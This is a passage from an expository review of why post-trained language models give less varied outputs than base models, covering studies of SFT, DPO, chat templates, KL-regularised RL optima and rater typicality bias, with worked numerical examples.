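Tuned models' outputs are less varied than base models' when quality is ignored, as in the other studies, though the small difference for SFT on programs could be chance. Once quality is taken into account, tuned models are more varied in every row.

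A tuned model can repeat itself more than a base model and still produce more different working programs. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The base model writes 8 that work, all different. The tuned model writes 28 that work, but half are duplicates, which leaves 14 different ones. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more different ones.

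The result for stories depends more on the scoring. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their qualities times 1 minus their similarity. Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256. The tuned pair scores twice as high despite having half the variety, because doubling the quality of both stories multiplies the score by four. The two pairs would tie if the formula counted quality only once. The judge is also a tuned model, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour text resembling their own.

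Shypula and colleagues and West and Potts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. West and Potts discarded invalid answers and kept drawing until they had enough valid ones, so a base model's failures didn't count against it. Shypula and colleagues fixed the number of draws, so each failure left one fewer valid answer to compare. Someone with an easy, reliable test of quality could do what West and Potts did. In the invented example, the base model would need about 112 attempts to produce 28 working programs, and more than 14 of them would probably be different. Someone who reads every reply, or who can't automatically pick out the good ones, is better off with the tuned model.

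Opinions and manner can't fail outright, as a program does when it crashes. If a base model answers a question about politics coherently, its answer is as valid as the assistant's, so losing variety among such answers is a real loss. The gain that Shypula and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how much of a base model's range of views survives tuning.

### What happens to people's writing

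Repetition that no single user notices can still add up across many users. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), which Matthews and Hamilton cite, found that AI help made individual stories better but made the stories as a set more alike.

Both effects can come from the same good advice. Suppose 100 writers would each have had a different idea, and an assistant gives 50 of them the same better idea. Their stories improve and the other 50 don't change. But the effective number of ideas, calculated from the chance that two stories share one, falls from 100 to about 4. Each of the 50 writers sees only the improvement in their own story. Using different assistants would help only if they gave different advice, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't.

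Work by Padmakumar and He suggests that tuning is partly responsible for the narrowing. According to Shypula and colleagues, it found that essays people wrote with an RLHF-tuned model were less varied than essays people wrote with a base model, at least when measured with embeddings. Both groups had help from a language model, so that help alone doesn't explain the difference.

It is less clear whether people's writing stays more uniform when they write without help. Jiang and colleagues cite early evidence that writing style and how people come up with ideas have changed since ChatGPT became popular. Measuring this requires text that people wrote by themselves, which is getting harder to collect. In a small pilot for a human baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts. They did not use the answers because they suspected language models had written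 most of them.

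## At which stage of training is variety lost?

An assistant's replies don't reveal which stage of post-training made them repetitive. An influential early post blamed the wrong one.

### The wrong suspect

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which popularised the term "mode collapse" for repetitive language models. It compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, and it often gave its tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci's probabilities were fairly even. When janus rewrote part of a reply about bugs and let the model continue, the reply often still ended with almost the same sentence.

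In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. Within two weeks, several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. By then janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the assumption. The choice of base model was also doubtful, because janus thought text-davinci-002 more likely descended from code-davinci-002.

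A follow-up post in March 2023 tried one of the number prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Overall, it found no special tendency for RLHF to narrow a model's output. RLHF can still narrow it if pushed too far. janus relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model whose stories ended up at a wedding party, whatever the opening, after the company over-trained it to write positive text.

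Comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of the training stages between them, so later studies measured variety after each stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed a series of models through a controlled pipeline. It found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the variety of next-token predictions and of whole replies differently, so the answer also depends on which kind of variety is measured.

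### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss of variety in the most detail so far in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They gave 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. Each checkpoint wrote 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers removed any reasoning that came before the answer, then measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between the replies.

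Besides the base model, the checkpoints come from three lines of training. Models in the Think line learn to reason at length before answering, and those in the Instruct line learn to answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third line, RL-Zero, has six models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

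| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety comes at SFT. The Instruct line seems to lose less at SFT and more at DPO, but its SFT loss is the net result of two rounds, because it started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. The first round left 38% of the base model's variety, and the second, on the Instruct data, raised that to 62%.

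Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think line's SFT used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Their explanation is plausible because SFT trains a model to match its examples. If two teachers wrote nearly all of them, the model's outputs will sound like those two teachers even if it samples faithfully and doesn't favor the mode. But the two lines also differ in where SFT started and in whether the examples contain reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

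The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
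| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety on contested topics and stories in both lines. These are the first two rows of the table, and they matter most to someone interested in a model's opinions and manner. The large losses from DPO in the Instruct line occur mainly on summaries, TruthfulQA, and some of the mathematics and programming tasks.

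Reinforcement learning alone left variety almost intact, but it also left much else unchanged. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, about the same as the base model's 56% and far below the final Think model's 93%. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Since the Think and Instruct recipes use DPO and verifiable rewards, their results are weak evidence of how RLHF with a reward model affects variety.

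In story writing, variety fell as judged quality rose. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi Score of 6.9, which means roughly seven effectively different stories. Both fully trained lines scored 2.6. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini picked the fully trained models' stories over the base model's about 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept a score of about 7 and won about half their comparisons. No checkpoint had both the base model's variety and the fully trained models' win rate, with the caveat that the judge was again a tuned model.

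### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training that removes the wrong ones lowers the average distance between answers without removing any correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured this distance both over all replies and over only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers.

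On GSM8K, the distance over all replies fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, and the distance over correct replies fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second fall is about 70% as large as the first, so most of the narrowing occurred among correct solutions.

The paper estimates this share at 83% on IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short programming problems) and under 10% on HumanEval. These percentages are rough. The same calculation from the published averages for the final Think model gives 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. The averages also cover different problems for different models, because a model's correct answers can be compared only on problems it solves at least twice, and for a weak model those are mostly easy ones. Still, both calculations rank the tasks in the same order.

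The choice of measure matters here too. For correct MBPP programs, a measure that compares the structure of the code fell from 0.93 to 0.59 between the base model and the final Think model. Some correct programs with similar text embeddings may have differed in structure, and some with different embeddings may have had similar structures.

Stories and opinions have no answer key, so nobody can make this split for them.

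### Taking away the reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could itself make their answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer at once. They conclude that this does not restore variety, and that the narrowing therefore lies in the network's weights. Their figures support this conclusion for most tasks but not for summaries.

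| Average distance between replies | Base | Think | Think, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |

Removing the reasoning returned variety on the Reddit posts almost to the base model's level, but quality fell. The judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it. For the news summaries, the figure dropped from 98% to 50%. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably comes from bad summaries, which can go wrong in many ways. On contested topics, where the loss of variety was among the largest, removing the reasoning made almost no difference.

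The sampling settings don't explain the results either. The main comparison ran the base model at a temperature of 0.6, but its recommended temperature is 1. At the recommended settings, its average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the main comparison probably understates its variety. The researchers did not repeat this check on the tuned models.

A separate trace used a temperature of 1 throughout. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed the older OLMo 2 7B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They gave ten replies to the same prompt, one after another, to a separate base model. If the earlier replies make the last one easy to predict, the replies are alike. The score is

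variety = plausibility × remaining surprise

where the remaining surprise is the last reply's average penalty per byte of text, given the other nine. The plausibility factor stops random characters from scoring highly.

On 150 everyday requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the total fall happened at the SFT stage. On 39 prompts chosen to invite different answers, the share was a little under two-thirds. But Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare prompt and the tuned models the same prompt in a chat template, so both the training and the prompt format changed between the base model and SFT.

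### The effect of the chat template

A chat template is the fixed formatting that a chat system puts around a user's words, including markers for the start of the text and labels for the user's and the assistant's turns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect by giving the same tuned model the same instruction with and without the template.

Across nine tasks at a temperature of 1, five tuned models gave less varied replies with the template than without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average distance between endings to a short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When a model wrote 1,024 random news items, most were about science with the template, whereas the bare instruction also produced plenty about sport, health and politics. The effect also appeared in a Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT only, so it doesn't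 depend on preference tuning.

Replacing the markers with meaningless ones while keeping the layout restored only a little variety. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety compared with the bare instruction.

Yun and colleagues tested whether the template also matters during training by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same instruction data with and without the template. The table shows the variety of each version's stories and its accuracy on two tests.

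| Template in training | Template in use | Story variety | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | no | not given | 26% | 18% |
| Yes | yes | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Yes | no | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| No | no | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

A model trained with the template and then run without it was more varied, but it did slightly worse on these two tests than the untuned base model. Dropping the template seems to switch off much of what SFT taught, good and bad. This complicates the claim that the loss of variety is fixed in the weights, because the weights are the same in both rows and only the prompt differs.

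The model that never saw a template gave more varied replies than the fully templated model on eight of the nine tasks. It was at least as accurate on the two tests in the table, but did worse on HumanEval. The difference in variety may be because chat markers are rare in ordinary text, so a model can learn one narrow style to go with them, while a bare instruction still resembles many kinds of pretraining text. However, this result comes from a single small model, and without a variety score for the base model, we can't tell how much of the loss was avoided.

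### Was the favourite answer there all along?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals answers the base model already favours. They first repeated part of the *Artificial Hivemind* study on tuned Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. For Olmo 3 7B, average similarity was already 0.79 after SFT and rose only to 0.83 by the end of training.

They describe the later increases as modest, but the size of the increase varies by model. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, similarity rose from 0.71 after SFT to 0.80 after DPO. Distance (1 minus similarity) fell from 0.29 to 0.20, so DPO removed about a third of the variety left after SFT. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show how much variety was lost during SFT.

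Their more direct evidence comes from metaphors about five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors on other topics, which taught it the form "X is a Y". None of the examples dealt with the five topics or used the images that the model later produced. Even so, when it wrote 100 metaphors per topic, it often repeated the same images, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The most common image for each topic appeared in 39% of the samples on average.

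They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the run. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the samples. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. When it used a food, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not learn to use it, even though the test prompt matched the training prompt word for word. The river still accounted for 48% of the metaphors about time.

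The model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. That is less than 1% of the roughly 1,000 examples, although the model trained on each copy about 14 times. The experiment supports the claim that one example is too few, which is narrower than Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT amplifies favourites and doesn't introduce them. Ordinary SFT sets contain millions of examples, often from a handful of teacher models with their own habits. A habit that recurs thousands of times in such a set is more like the repeated metaphor than the single example.

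The last experiment involved no training. Three base models completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and similar prompts about the other topics, and their answers were fairly varied. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of each prompt. With this opening, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors about time used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. So a base model can be about as repetitive as an assistant if the prompt makes it write like one.

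But time is an extreme case. Across the five topics and three models, the median share of the favourite was 34%, and for nostalgia it was as low as 16%. The favourites also changed with tuning. Llama 3.1's base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After the small fine-tuning run, it preferred a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the favourites for time (a river) and doubt (a shadow) stayed the same, so SFT did more than strengthen the base model's existing favourites.

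The examples in the prompt also mattered. When the prompt listed three well-known metaphors before asking about time, 82% of Llama 3.1's answers compared time to a river. When it listed three less conventional ones, the share fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers used images other than the river or the thief. A list of clichés is good evidence that the next item is a cliché, so a model that predicts text well should mostly answer with clichés, and its answers are then accurate samples of what would follow that prompt, even though they vary little.

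### How far do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates the two things that SFT can change. As described earlier, a base model's prediction is a weighted average over the kinds of author who might be writing:

P(river) = w × P(river | assistant-like author) + (1 − w) × P(river | anyone else)

Here w is the weight on an assistant-like author. Suppose w is 5% after a bare prompt, an assistant-like author picks the river 87% of the time, and everyone else picks it 10% of the time. The base model then writes about a river 14% of the time. If SFT only raises w to 100%, the share rises to 87%, although the model has learned nothing new about time or rivers. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." can raise w without any training, and leaving out the chat template may lower it again in a tuned model.

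SFT can also change what the assistant-like author writes. Small examples include the repeated sandwich, the favourites that changed after fine-tuning, and the variety that returned when Olmo 3's developers retrained the Think checkpoint on broader data. Both changes can happen in the same run, and both appear as a loss of variety at SFT when researchers compare a base model given a bare prompt with a tuned model in a chat.

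Both the stage traces and the metaphor experiments show that much of the narrowing is present after SFT, before any preference tuning. Their results differ on whether it comes from the SFT data or from the base model, and differences in method make it hard to choose between the two explanations. One study used 15 tasks and a temperature of 0.6, while the other used metaphors for most of its argument and a temperature of 1. A request for a metaphor about time has a stock answer that many people have written down, but a request for a view on a contested topic may not, and on such topics the Think line lost three-quarters of its variety at SFT.

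A base model's favourite may not come from ordinary human writing, because pretraining text can include conversations with earlier assistants or, as with Olmo 3, instruction data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may need less prompting to converge because it saw more text of this kind, but they did not search any model's training text. If they are right, some of the preferences found in base models come from the post-training of other models.

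### An experiment to decide between them

A decisive test would vary the pretraining text and the SFT data separately. Researchers would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes assistant conversations. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model on replies from two teacher models, and a separate copy on many human writers' replies to the same instructions. The template, prompts and temperature would stay the same. Each base model would also answer the test prompts with and without an assistant-style opening.

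If favourites come from ordinary human text, the model pretrained without assistant text should still converge on the river after "Sure! Happy to help.", and both kinds of SFT data should lead to much the same answers. If they come from assistant text in pretraining, that model should stay varied until SFT. If they come from the SFT data, they should match the teachers' favourites regardless of the base model, and replies from many writers should preserve more variety. The experiment needs to record which answers dominate as well as how varied they are, because two models can be equally repetitive but favour different answers.

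Pretraining two models takes a lot of compute, but a version that needs less could use Olmo 3's published checkpoints. Researchers could put the assistant-style opening in front of all 15 tasks and run them on the final base model and on a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added. The average distance was 0.32 for the final base model with its usual prompts and about 0.12 after SFT in the Think line. If the opening alone brought the base model close to 0.12 without a matching loss of quality, SFT would mainly have made the model write as an assistant all the time. If the distance stayed near 0.32, the narrowing would have to come from the SFT examples.

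## Why do preference tuning and reinforcement learning narrow the output?

SFT trains a model to match text, whereas preference tuning and reinforcement learning train it to increase a reward, usually minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. In RLHF, the reference is normally the model after SFT. Even a model that best balances reward and penalty can produce far less varied output than its reference model. Imperfect training tends to narrow the output further.

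### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence from one distribution to another usually differs from the divergence in the opposite direction. With p for a target distribution and q for the model's, the two versions are

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Forward KL is large when the model almost never gives an output that is common in the target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining and SFT both minimise forward KL. Reverse KL is large when the model often gives an output that is rare in the target.

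Suppose 49% of people answer a question with 10, 49% with 90 and 2% with 50. Suppose also that a crude model has only two options, neither of which matches these proportions.

| Model's probabilities for 10, 50 and 90 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL is lower for the even spread, which covers both common answers but produces 50 far too often. Reverse KL is lower for the model that concentrates on 10 and rarely produces 90. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". "Mode" here means a cluster of probable outputs, and "mode-seeking" describes how a model fits a target it can't match, not how outputs are decoded. If a model can match the target exactly, doing so brings both divergences to zero, so minimizing either one gives the same result.

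RLHF usually penalizes the reverse KL between the tuned model and the reference model. The optimum shows that the direction of this penalty explains little of the loss of variety.

### The best possible tuned model

Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of a reply y, R(y) for its reward and q(y) for the tuned model's probability. Training tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / ref(y)]

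Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

Now let Z be the sum of ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all replies, and define a distribution G:

G(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

Substituting G gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖G)

Z does not depend on the tuned model, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when q equals G. At this optimum, each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO uses the same formula, but solves it for the reward and fits the result directly to people's choices, so it needs no separate reward model.

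The table shows an example with three possible replies, A, B and C, which have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. For several values of β, it gives the optimal probabilities and the effective number of answers, calculated from their entropy.

| β | A | B | C | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 2.82 |
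| 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 2.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.1, B's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, relative to the others. At β = 0.01 the factor is exp(20), and A and C together have a probability of about five in a billion. A strong penalty can leave variety unchanged or even raise it slightly, because as the penalty weakens, B's probability approaches A's before passing it. A is always 2.5 times as probable as C, since they have the same reward. If all three had equal rewards, the factor would cancel and the optimal probabilities would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every β.

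The system still draws tuned replies at random. One could get the same distribution of replies without training by sampling from the reference model and discarding some of the results. For β = 0.1, one would keep every B and keep each A or C with probability exp(−2), about 14%. B would then make up 76% of the remaining replies. Training builds this filter into the model's probabilities, so plain sampling produces the filtered distribution. A tuned model that gives B every time is therefore still sampling, not searching for the most probable text, and B was not the reference model's most probable answer.

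### Exponential gaps and inherited odds

For any two replies a and b, Z cancels from the formula:

G(a) / G(b) = [ref(a) / ref(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The odds between two replies grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better reply more than 10⁴³ times as probable as one that was equally likely before training. No reward model is accurate enough to justify such odds. Random errors of even 0.01 in the scores would shift the odds between two equally good replies by factors in the tens of thousands.

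The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. Nonetheless, KL penalties have tended to become weaker. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, early RLHF work adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen budget. Developers now usually fix β at a small value, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty.

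When two replies earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative odds from the reference model. This often happens in mathematics and programming tasks, where any correct reply earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to use one correct method as another, so is the optimum. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design, because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward reply has a high probability. But if collapse is judged by how much training changed the model, this doesn't count, because the reference model already favored one method. With a more varied reference model, the optimum would be more varied too.

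Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit of this process the "filtered model", which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The optimum approaches this limit quickly. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct reply rise by a factor of exp(1/β), so at β = 0.1 a model that is right 1% of the time becomes right 99.6% of the time. In principle, reinforcement learning with a checker can make a model nearly always correct without changing the odds between any two correct answers.

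### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

GX-Chen and colleagues also worked out the optimum when the penalty is the forward divergence, KL(ref‖q):

G(y) = β × ref(y) ÷ (Λ − R(y))

Λ is the only number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replies A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.21, 0.71 and 0.08 at β = 0.1, and 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 at β = 0.01. The forward penalty leaves A and C with more probability than the reverse penalty does, but B still gets nearly all of it when the penalty is weak. Replies with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

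The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" fail here. With the reverse penalty, training minimises the reverse divergence from G, not from the reference model, and G may be broad or narrow depending on β and the rewards. A flexible enough model can match G whether G is broad or narrow. With the forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training does not in general follow the gradient of a forward divergence to any fixed target, so it need not be mass-covering. They also cite work which found that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, may have accidentally estimated the forward penalty instead of the intended reverse one.

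For a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* predicted from the rewards and reference probabilities alone that the optimum would switch from the more familiar answer to the better one at a β of about 0.132. The trained models switched between 0.15 and 0.10. According to the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract, the KL penalty helps set both the target and the divergence that training minimises, so its role is "more nuanced" than either label suggests.

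Dymetman gives a reason why the direction may still matter. The argument about G assumes that the network can match G. To sample from the filtered model, a network would have to weight every possible next token by the chance that the reply eventually turns out correct, and no real network can compute that exactly. Dymetman argues that a network that can't match G does better on the objective by concentrating on a few answers it can reliably get right.

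In a small example of his, a base model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. One candidate model keeps almost the right proportions among the correct answers but is wrong 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer and is wrong only 2% of the time. Under the objective, this narrower candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both, but it may not be available.

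GX-Chen and colleagues are right that reverse KL does not by itself imply a narrow optimum, but Dymetman uses theory and toy experiments to show how training could still produce a model with narrower output than the optimum. We don't yet know how far large networks fall short of G.

### When raters prefer familiar wording

Rewards can also favour the replies that the reference model already gives most often. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They model the reward as

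R(y) = true quality of y + α log ref(y)

plus noise, where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

G(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among replies of equal quality, only the power of the reference probability remains. That is the formula for a lower temperature, applied to whole replies instead of single tokens. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Without the bias, equal quality would have left the reference probabilities unchanged.

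This kind of narrowing moves the output towards the reference model's own mode. It matters most where many replies are about equally good, as with jokes, stories and small talk, because a slight preference for the familiar can determine which one the model gives.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable reply also got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Both estimates are far above zero, the value that would mean no bias.

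The result is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence of why they do. Clear, well-organised writing is more predictable than muddled writing, and matching the pairs on correctness does not remove that difference. Part of α may therefore reflect a preference for better writing.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α as 0.57 using log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Inserting 0.57 directly with β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7, which is far too high for a long text. For a 200-token reply, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of 0.00285 on the total, so the power is about 1.03. Even this power can have a large effect, because whole replies differ enormously in probability. For example, suppose two equally good replies differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token. If α is in the same units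 as the reward, the more familiar reply gains 0.285 in reward, and at β = 0.1 training raises its odds relative to the other by a factor of 17.

West and Potts's poem contests are consistent with this, since the judges' preferences had almost nothing to do with originality. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias would narrow the output even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. This bias adds to the effect of the exponential gaps, because a small β magnifies a preference for familiar text just as it magnifies any other difference in reward.

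### One reward for people who disagree

Raters often disagree about which of two replies is better. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from early RLHF projects with trained raters. Standard RLHF nevertheless gives each reply a single reward, using the Bradley–Terry model:

share of people who prefer a to b = exp(R(a)) ÷ [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))]

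Suppose that a is a gentle reply to a request for criticism and b is a blunt one. If 51% prefer a, its reward is higher by log(51/49), or about 0.04. With no penalty, the model that earns the most reward always gives the gentle reply, because any positive gap is enough. With a penalty, the share of gentle replies at the optimum depends on β and on where the model started, as the table shows.

| β | Reference model gentle 50% of the time | Reference model gentle 20% of the time |
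|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% |

Only one of the six cases reproduces the raters' 51%, and it needs an even start and a β of exactly 1. A strong penalty preserves whatever imbalance the reference model had, while a weak one turns a near-tie into near-certainty. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". Their argument holds even when the reward model is accurate. Here the reward matches the raters' 51% exactly, and the distortion comes from the optimisation.

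One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimal output probabilities are then proportional to exp(R), where R is the reward, so the tuned model reproduces a 51% to 49% preference exactly. In experiments, a version restricted to natural-sounding text reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B.

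A 51% preference for gentle replies could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers them, or from one split into two camps with fixed and opposite tastes. In the first population, an assistant that is always gentle does little harm. In the second, it gives nearly half the people replies they dislike every time. An assistant that is gentle 51% of the time and blunt otherwise is no better for the second population, because it chooses between the two without regard to who is asking. The pooled reward is the same in both populations, so training on it pushes the assistant the same way in either case.

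### Why a higher reward does not protect variety

Average reward doesn't measure how varied a model's replies are. If every right answer earns 1, a model that always gives the same right answer scores 1, and so does a model that gives a thousand different right answers. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over all such models. Any KL penalty, however weak, breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model. Without a penalty, the result depends on the path training takes.

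Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for a simple model with one adjustable score per answer. As training raises the average reward in very small steps, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, because the model learns about an answer only as often as it gives it.

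Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more likely one gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the other gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Both gain on the wrong answer, but the more likely one also gains on the other right answer, even though they earn the same reward. If we follow the equation forward, the odds between the two right answers start at 5 to 3 and grow to about 3 to 1 when the wrong answer is down to 2%, and to about 7 to 1 when it is down to 0.2%.

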